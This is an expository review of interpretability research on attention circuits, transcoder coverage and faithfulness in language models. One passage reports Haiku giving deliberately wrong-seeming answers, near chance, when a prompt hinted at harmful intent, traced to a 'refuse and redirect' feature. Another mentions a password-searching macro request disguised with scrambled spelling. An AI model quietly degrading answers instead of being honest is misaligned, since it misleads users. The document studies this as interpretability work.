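The banana case is the clearest sign that frozen attention patterns can hide the central step of a computation. Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the computation one might expect, in which the model works out that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question.

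Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things and "No" to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong inputs from the word "banana", and those inputs varied somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that clearly explained the opposite answers. Different heads carried the edge in each case: what they call concordance heads for yellow, and discordance heads for red. Pairing "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. The QK circuits therefore computed whether the colour fits the fruit, and a graph with frozen patterns omits that computation.

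The interventions support this account. On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues changed only the query-side input to these heads, raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" at moderate steering strengths. Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several things have to match before a statement counts as correct, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

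The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A query-side feature for numbers five apart matches the "5", and again there was no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain an attention score, but the attention weight determines how much information moves, and it also depends on the scores at every other position. The table shows a head dividing its attention between just two positions.

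| Change | First score | Second score | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Remove a term worth 2 from the first score | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raise the second score to 5 instead | 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Add 3 to both original scores | 7 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In the third row, the first position's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.27 even though its QK attributions are unchanged, so they can't explain the fall. The last row shows that a term that adds the same amount at every position has no effect on the weights, however large it is. Pairing a query feature with the key-side bias gives a term of roughly this kind, and it could rank first in a list sorted by size.

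A term's importance also depends on how close the positions' scores are. If two positions score 4 and 2, removing a term worth 2 from the first position's score lowers its attention weight by 0.38. If the scores were 10 and 2, removing the same amount would lower it by about 0.002.

For two positions there is an exact remedy. Softmax makes the ratio of their weights depend only on the difference between their scores:

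$$\frac{A_{i1}}{A_{i2}} = e^{\,s_{i1} - s_{i2}} .$$

Each attention score is a sum of terms, so the difference between two positions' scores is too, and we can see which terms favour the first position over the second. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses this approach to study why one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers attends to the indirect object rather than the first mention of the subject. But a real prompt may have hundreds of competing positions, each needing its own comparison.

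Other methods summarise the competition between positions. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) ranks earlier components by how much their contributions to the scores vary across positions, so it ignores any contribution that is the same at every position. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the derivative of softmax, which gives the change in each weight for a small change in each score. This accounts for competition, but is accurate only for small changes. At weights of 0.88 and 0.12, the derivative is about 0.105, so the method predicts that removing a term worth 2 from the first score would lower the first weight to 0.67, when the true value is 0.50.

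*Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, describes a case in which competition between features determined the model's answer. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When a sentence before each question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. But features for harmful content on the key side interacted negatively with a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side, which lowered the attention scores enough that the model often chose the wrong option. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

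Lowering the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably undo the effect. Raising it on the incorrect option worked better, restoring accuracy to 81%. As in the third row of the table, the correct option gains attention because the incorrect option loses some. The QK attributions for the correct option alone would not show this.

Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, at all positions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter. About nine months later, Luger and colleagues still studied only one query-key pair at a time. They give the example of a head that attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B. The head only needs to give A a higher score, but their method could not detect this rule.

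### Position, errors and generality

The account also omits position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys according to each token's position, so an attention score depends partly on information that is not in the residual stream. If a prompt mentioned several aunts, the model would presumably need to favor the most recent one, and Kamath and colleagues leave open how it would do so.

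Error nodes limit how far back the explanation goes. In the World War II question, the "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from "end of World War 2" features in the question. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so the step where the model identifies the right year remains unexplained.

An explanation of attention on one prompt also may not give a rule that holds for others. Luger and colleagues studied a head that, among other jobs, links the two parts of a year such as 1776, which is split into the tokens "1" and "776". On individual examples, QK attributions paired a "1" feature with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggested that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that the attributions had not indicated.

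### Finding query-key directions without autoencoders

QK attributions can't be better than the features they use. Two methods from 2026 look for the relevant directions in the queries and keys themselves.

The first, ACC++, comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The name refers to attention-causal communication, the idea that heads communicate through a few directions that cause later heads to attend where they do. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes a head's query-key matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each pairing one query-side direction $u_k$ with one key-side direction $v_k$:

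$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the piece. A candidate signal is whatever one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, removes the most important one, recomputes the weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become arrows in the diagram, and the method then applies the same procedure to the heads that sent them.

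ACC++ works with the attention weight after softmax, so it credits a signal for favouring one position over its competitors but not for raising all the scores equally. It also includes rotary position embeddings in the calculation. It therefore addresses two of the gaps in QK attributions, at least for one head attending to one token. It doesn't list every influence, because it stops as soon as the weight is low enough. Its nodes are whole heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't explain what happens inside an MLP layer.

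For the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ circuits have 87 nodes on average. An earlier version of the method, which replaced softmax with a linear approximation and chose directions and components separately, gave 688. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depend heavily on the order of the two names in the prompt, and the heads receive systematically different signals across different forms of the prompt. A single diagram for the whole task averages over these differences.

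Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The choice of directions may partly explain why the other signals were not. Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) points out that several features can line up with them only if the features are also nearly at right angles. Superposition makes that less likely.

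Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start by choosing a feature. They collect pairs of queries and keys in which the key matches the query on that feature, and other pairs in which it doesn't, keeping everything else as constant as possible. For each group they average the products $q k^\top$ of query and key vectors. Subtracting one average from the other cancels what the groups have in common and leaves the directions along which the head detects a match. In a toy model with known features, this recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had room for all of them, but failed when the head had to store them in superposition.

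Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. They needed only one direction for each of five categories. When they swapped two items' components along these directions, much but not all of the attention moved from one item to the other, so other features must also affect the scores.

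A second test used prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. The heads used both the order in which the objects appeared (two or three directions) and the identity of the object (nine or ten). Changing either set of directions moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also divide it exactly into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. The method's main limitation is that the researcher has to know which feature to look for, so it can measure the size of the remainder but can't identify what it consists of.

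## Can attention be split into units that a diagram can show?

QK attributions and related methods explain why a given head attended to a given token. They treat each head as a unit, but heads may be poor units for the same reason neurons are. One head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job. A diagram with one node per head would then combine unrelated jobs in one node and split other jobs across several.

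### One head, several jobs

Researchers usually assign a head its role in a circuit by running it on prompts for one task. HeadVis shows what the same head does across ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues found that this rarely matches the role assigned from a single task.

The Haiku head that links the two parts of a year such as 1776 also does two other things. It helps the model measure the length of the current line by attending from one newline to an earlier one, which is the role earlier research had found. It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". When Luger and colleagues projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the directions in which they vary most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each projection. A diagram of line breaking could therefore describe this head correctly but omit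 most of what it does.

The answer-selection head's queries, keys and outputs, by contrast, form one continuous cloud. Its key matrix also maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, although these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. Both findings fit the suspicion that this head has a single general job.

A third head seems to detect the odd one out. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities are all in one country, when one of them is not. In 98% of these, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. But many examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit this rule. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, because an earlier head had copied Zambia features onto "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit.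 Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. So the controlled prompts captured only part of the head's behaviour, and the tokens alone could not have shown why it attended to "a".

A head can do several jobs without superposition because it writes along many directions, and later layers can distinguish its jobs by direction. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to determine which one applies. A diagram could split a head of this kind into several nodes. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is one.

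### One job, several heads

A computation split across attention heads is harder to diagram than one done by a single head. Suppose a feature is 1 on French words and 0 elsewhere, and the model uses two heads to mark where the French begins. Head A attends to the current token and copies the feature's value, while head B attends to the previous token and writes the value there with its sign reversed.

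| | the | phrase | bon | appétit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head A writes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head B writes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the sum marks the start of the French text. A single head reading this feature could not produce that sum. Attention weights are positive and the OV circuit applies the same transformation at every position, so the head could average the two values but not subtract one from the other.

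The same two heads could also do other jobs, each using a different mix of the heads' attention patterns, so a layer could do more jobs than it has heads. This is called attention superposition, and Anthropic researchers have built a toy case with five such jobs on two heads.

The best evidence from a real language model is in *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, who call their results preliminary. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, letting each learned feature use its own mix of heads. They then trained a version in which each feature had to use a single head. At the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. In the version that allowed mixes, they commonly found features that attend positively to the current token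 and negatively to the previous one, as in the French example. They don't know what these features are for, but suggest that the features may detect changes from one token to the next.

Jobs may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors (what the heads read from each token before writing it elsewhere) from two layers. It used about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

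In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned new attention units for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and traced each unit's output back to the original heads. For about half of the units, one head supplied at least 90% of the output. About a quarter needed two heads to reach that share, and the rest needed three or more.

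All of this evidence is indirect. A feature that can mix heads has more freedom than one tied to a single head, so it should fit somewhat better even if the model has no attention superposition. And a learned unit that draws on three heads may reflect the learning method more than the model. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, who include Jermyn, still suspected that some jobs are spread over several heads but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together.

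### Three kinds of learned unit

If heads are the wrong nodes, researchers can try to learn better ones, much as transcoders replace neurons with features. The three main designs differ in where their attention patterns come from.

| Design | What it learns to reproduce | Attention patterns | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | A layer's attention output, from that same output | The model's own | What the layer delivered |
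| Multitoken transcoder | The attention output, or the stream after the layer, from the stream before it | Learned mixes of the model's own | What moved and from where |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | The attention output, from the stream before it | Newly learned | What moved and from where; why it attended there, with further analysis |

An attention-output autoencoder is the simplest to train because it needs only one token position at a time. The layer's output is a sum over heads and earlier positions, so the input to a feature with encoder vector $e_f$ splits exactly (apart from a constant):

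$$e_f^\top y_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; e_f^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j .$$

A researcher can therefore see which heads and tokens activated the feature, even if many heads contributed. But the weights $A^h_{ij}$ are still taken as given, as in an ordinary attribution graph. Ge and colleagues used such autoencoders alongside their transcoders. Jermyn and colleagues added them to graphs made with cross-layer transcoders, and the resulting graphs showed the layer and position of each attention step. They found this only moderately useful, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

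A multitoken transcoder is the substitute with free mixes described above. For each feature $k$, an encoder computes an activation $a_k(x_j)$ at every source token. The feature then moves this activation using its own pattern, a weighted sum of the original heads' patterns, and a decoder vector $d_k$ writes the result:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h m_{kh} A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_k(x_j) .$$

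The weights $m_{kh}$ are fixed for each feature and can be negative. One feature in the 18-layer model attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. The transcoder can show this behaviour but not how the heads detect surprising items, because it inherits the original attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues assessed the transcoder's error by comparing designs, such as the single-head version, so their results don't give a single figure for how much of the layer it misses.

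Lorsa also learns the attention patterns. Each unit has a query-key circuit like an ordinary head's, but it reads one number from each token and writes along one direction. At each position, the layer keeps only the units with the largest outputs. He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, 64 of which are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, 128 of which are active per token. The replacement layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals.

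The units can be quite specific. Given "36+62=", three of the Llama units read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. He and colleagues also had a language model describe Lorsa units and autoencoder features, then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa did better than the autoencoders in six, worse in three and about equally well in 15.

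Lorsa's default version left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained in one test. Its error is generally higher than that of an attention-output autoencoder, which has the easier task of reproducing its own input. The two errors are correlated, so the methods may both miss some of the same structure.

When He and colleagues reused the original query-key matrices unchanged, the unexplained share rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They take this to mean that Lorsa learns information about attention that the original matrices don't contain. The new patterns may help a circuit diagram by separating jobs that the original heads combine, but an explanation of why a Lorsa unit attends somewhere doesn't necessarily explain why the model's own heads do.

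### Why the attention pattern is harder to split

All three designs simplify what attention moves between tokens much more than how it selects those tokens. In Lorsa, 64 units share each query-key circuit in Pythia and 128 share each one in Llama, and each circuit has as many dimensions as an original head's. He et al. tried using fewer dimensions, but the error rose sharply. So even when a unit's output is simple, the causes of its attention pattern can be complicated, and a researcher needs QK attributions to find them.

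Jermyn and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple matching rules. Each rule paired one query-side feature with one key-side feature and ignored all others. They struggled to get the error in the pattern below about 25% with a reasonable number of active rules. About a thousand rules for induction accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, and adding more rules didn't help. They suspect that single-direction rules can't reproduce the patterns, but they don't rule out a problem with training.

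Allowing each unit only one output direction also splits up behaviour that follows a single rule. A head that copies any repeated word has one rule but many possible outputs, so it has to be divided into separate units, such as one for copying "you" and another for copying surnames. Luger and colleagues argue that some of these behaviours might be easier to understand whole. The better unit may then have several dimensions, and researchers have little experience interpreting such units. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size by grouping features that use similar mixes of heads, but the group sizes varied smoothly, with no sign of separate simple and complex types.

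### Replacing attention and MLP layers together

Lorsa units can serve as nodes in a circuit diagram alongside transcoder features. He et al. replaced the attention layers of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa units and the MLP layers with transcoders, and recovered an induction circuit. They found little else of interest, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities.

The same research group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, later extended the approach to what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that draws such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each graph includes attention units as nodes, and selecting one lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. The tool therefore shows both the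 movement of information and some of the reasons for it. But "complete" refers to the kinds of layer replaced. The attention units and the transcoders can each miss part of what the original layers compute, and either can reach the right output by different steps.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to this whole family of methods because a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it imitates, which makes its features hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. They instead split each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. They train the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any given token. The output must hold up when the other pieces are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen by a search for the most damaging ones. This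 is stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once, because two pieces that cancel each other would pass that test even if removing either one alone changed the answer.

In attention layers, this method finds pieces that span several heads and still perform interpretable computations. The pieces are parts of the model's original weights, which removes one reason to doubt that they reflect the model's own computation. Braun and colleagues have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, so it is too early to say whether it would work on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

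### Retraining the model to attend less

Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took trained models and gave every query-key pair in every head a gate that is either open or shut. The attention weight becomes

$$G_{ij} A_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} \in \{0, 1\},$$

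where the probability of an open gate depends on the match between the query and the key. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss near a chosen target. A shut gate makes the contribution exactly zero, whereas ordinary softmax leaves at least a small weight on every position.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its query-key pairs, which is fewer than ten pairs per head in a 64-token text. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. With these increases, the models gave the correct next token about 2% and 4% less probability (geometric mean). OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. Performance therefore fell only slightly by these measures, though Draye and colleagues trained on short texts: 64 tokens for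 GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

The diagrams became much simpler. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of the attribution carried by an edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Computing these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours, because a shut gate contributes nothing.

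For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. The keys for the five heads depended on both "opposite" and "large" features. This broadly agrees with what Draye and colleagues call the "opposite of" graph from Kamath and colleagues' work on Haiku.

But these graphs explain the retrained model. Draye and colleagues' conclusion that much of the computation in attention is redundant doesn't quite follow from the sparsity, because the training changes the weights and can reorganise how the model's parts connect. They also trained the sparse model to match the original's predictions, but it may compute them differently. The original GPT-2 may use dozens of heads for a task that the sparse version does with five. One could test this directly by keeping only the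 sparse model's selected query-key pairs in the original GPT-2 and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

This objection matters less if people use the sparse model instead of the original, because the diagram then at least describes the model in use. People could also use models trained with sparse weights from the start. Even so, Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. When a gate opens, we still need to explain why the query and key matched.

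## How much of the MLP computation do the features capture?

Transcoder features that replace a model's MLP layers can miss part of what the layers compute (a coverage problem). They can also produce the right outputs by steps the model doesn't take (a mechanism problem). A transcoder can improve on one while getting worse on the other, so each needs its own tests.

### Measuring coverage

We can measure coverage by how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. The matrices used for pruning already contain this information. The entry $A_{v,u}$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$, using absolute values, and $B$ adds up influence along paths of every length. Only the prompt's tokens and the error nodes lack incoming edges, so every path traced backwards from the output token $t$ must end at one or the other. Their influence on $t$ therefore sums to 1:

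$$\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,e} \;+\; \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{errors}} B_{t,r} = 1 .$$

The replacement score is the first of these sums. It is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features alone. The completeness score considers one step at a time. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features and tokens, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}} ,$$

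an average over all nodes with inputs, weighted by each node's influence on the output (the output itself has a weight of 1). These are the definitions that Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out, following Ameisen and colleagues.

Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and the features and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because each of the three steps loses 20% of the remaining influence.

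Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their 18-layer model, which completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features score 0.78 and 0.37. The two designs cover each step about equally well, but their replacement scores are far apart.

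Path length probably explains most of the gap between the two replacement scores. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If each step kept the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. This rough calculation mixes two prompts, but its results are close to the reported values, which suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its graphs have fewer steps. The higher score is an improvement only if the model itself takes so few steps.

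Zhuo and colleagues report newer values for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their cross-layer transcoder keeps the 360 features with the strongest output for each token and has no sparsity penalty. Training determines how those features are distributed across the model's 36 layers. They compared this transcoder with a version that keeps ten features in every layer and with the JumpReLU design that Ameisen and colleagues used, averaging the scores over 100 prompts.

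| Cross-layer transcoder | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best version, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The prompts were also somewhat favourable, since Zhuo and colleagues used only those the model completed correctly. We can't tell from these figures whether coverage has improved since 2025, because the model, the prompts and the transcoder size all differ.

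The table also shows that reconstruction error does not reliably predict graph quality. The JumpReLU version reproduces the MLP outputs least accurately but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

### Is the missing part noise?

An average score can hide prompts on which the graph explains almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to write an office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what activated the refusal features. They point out that the transcoder was likely to do badly on this prompt because it is unlike typical text. But people studying refusals will often be interested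 in unusual prompts like this one.

Ameisen and colleagues call the unobserved part of the computation "dark matter". An MLP layer always gives the same output for the same input, so the error can't be noise in the strict sense. The error matters if it contains structure that affects the model's behaviour.

Some of the error has structure, since larger transcoders turn part of it into features. For Zhuo and colleagues' design, the unexplained variance falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so doubling $m$ reduces it by about 11%. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. This extrapolation is speculative because they fitted the trend over only a fourfold range, but it suggests that scaling alone would be an inefficient way to remove the error nodes.

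The error is also concentrated in particular layers. With ten features per layer, the unexplained variance was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Letting the layers share one feature budget lowered the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A graph might therefore account for the early and late parts of a computation well but leave much of the middle to error nodes.

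Another part of the error is a linear function of the layer's input, since the skip connections that Lindsey and colleagues tried in GPT-2 lowered the reconstruction error at the same sparsity. The graphs didn't improve, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect this is because the skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers and amplify their effects.

The refusal example is the best evidence here that the error can contain computation that matters. To refuse, the model had to recognise the request in the scrambled words, but the graph has almost no features on those words that could account for this. On ordinary prompts, the error probably mixes computation that matters with detail that hardly affects the answer.

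Neither score measures mistakes in how people interpret the features. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught this because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Features for harmful requests or unknown people can't be tested on every possible input, so their labels may be wrong more often. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artifacts.

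### Does the substitute respond as the model does?

Coverage scores describe the replacement model, so they don't show whether the original model works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing the original model and comparing the results with what the graphs implied.

On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activation. They also measured how removing one feature changed the activations of later features. Between the graph's influence scores and these effects, the Spearman correlation was 0.72. (This measure compares two rankings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship.)

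That is a strong relationship, but the test is lenient. The influence scores come from absolute values, so the test doesn't check whether the graph correctly shows which features excite others and which suppress them. Some of the agreement also follows from the design of the experiment, which is almost certain to confirm direct edges.

Their broadest test compared the local replacement model with the original. They applied the same disturbance to both at a single token, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer on, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. These figures fit together: for two changes of equal size, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives an error of

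$$2(1 - 0.8) = 0.4 .$$

So one layer on, the local replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right but the direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the change gets gradually less accurate, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause this. In the original model, a disturbance that makes the residual stream larger also makes the divisor larger, which dampens the disturbance. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so it lacks this damping. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test leaves out any errors from treating attention as fixed.

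Larger transcoders had better coverage scores, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and considerably worse at predicting their size. A developer who chose a transcoder by its replacement score could therefore end up with one that predicts interventions less well.

These results are compatible with the published case studies, in which interventions usually had the expected effects, because the case studies used less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed a whole group of features at once, checked whether other features and outputs rose or fell, and used the layer at which the intervention had the largest effect. A graph can pass such checks while being wrong about many individual influences. They conclude that the circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with much room for improvement.

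### Same outputs, different steps

The loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features, which a cross-layer graph can't show, matters for predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose we suppressed the Denmark features halfway through the model. If the loop is real, this would weaken the later Copenhagen features, which would in turn weaken the Denmark features after them. The cross-layer graph has no later Copenhagen features, so we couldn't use it to predict this.

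Merging layers is less worrying when they only repeat the same information, because showing the repetition as one feature omits little of interest. In many models, the residual stream grows rapidly from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote, so the model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to read it. But merging a loop between two concepts hides an interaction, and the sparsity penalty encourages the transcoder to merge both kinds of chain.

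The distribution of features across layers in Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder suggests that such merging is common. The transcoder uses about 14 features per token in layer 16 and 0.9 in layer 36, the last, because features from earlier layers already reconstruct part of the late layers' output. A graph would therefore attribute some of the late layers' work to those earlier features. This could be harmless if the late layers mostly amplify what earlier layers computed, but the reconstruction error doesn't show whether they do.

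Transcoders can also replace a model's method of calculation with a different one. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show something like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, which preserves information but not its geometry. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict and describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method.

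It is hard to settle such cases in a real model because nobody knows the correct circuit. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, therefore built a model whose mechanism is known exactly. It computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder recovers these two features for each number. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

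$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

to the output, with $\lambda$ and $b$ as constants. This feature recognises $p$ and writes the answer in one go. It satisfies the sparsity penalty because one active feature does the work of three, but the original model does nothing special with $p$.

The transcoder can match the original's outputs on $p$ while using a different mechanism, and a small change to the input reveals the difference. Raising $x_1$ slightly above 1 raises only $y_1$ in the original, whereas the memorising feature would raise $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ together. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's, which essentially removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

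Olah calls these results very preliminary and asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. They show that a transcoder can get the mechanism wrong in a simple setting, but not how often this happens in language models. One reason to expect less trouble in practice is that a per-layer transcoder has to match the model after every step, which rules out many alternative methods. This constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because one feature can write the results of several steps.

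### Do features beat plain neurons?

The case for transcoders rests on the claim that neurons are poor units of analysis. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting neuron activations below various thresholds to zero and comparing the remaining neurons with transcoder features. They measured reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, using two interpretability measures that relied on a language model's judgement. Cross-layer transcoders did best on every measure, and per-layer transcoders also clearly beat neurons.

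Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue for a better test of neurons. They kept only the most active neurons for each token, typically about 50, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. At first the neurons did badly, as in the earlier comparison. But when they multiplied the pruned layer's output by a single learned matrix, the neuron-based replacement matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, though it still reproduced the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

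This result may partly reflect a difference in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correcting matrix to match the model's predictions as well as its MLP outputs, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to match the outputs. Lindsey and colleagues found that training transcoders on the final predictions also brought those predictions closer to the original model's, but didn't improve the replacement score. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of unit on the same objective.

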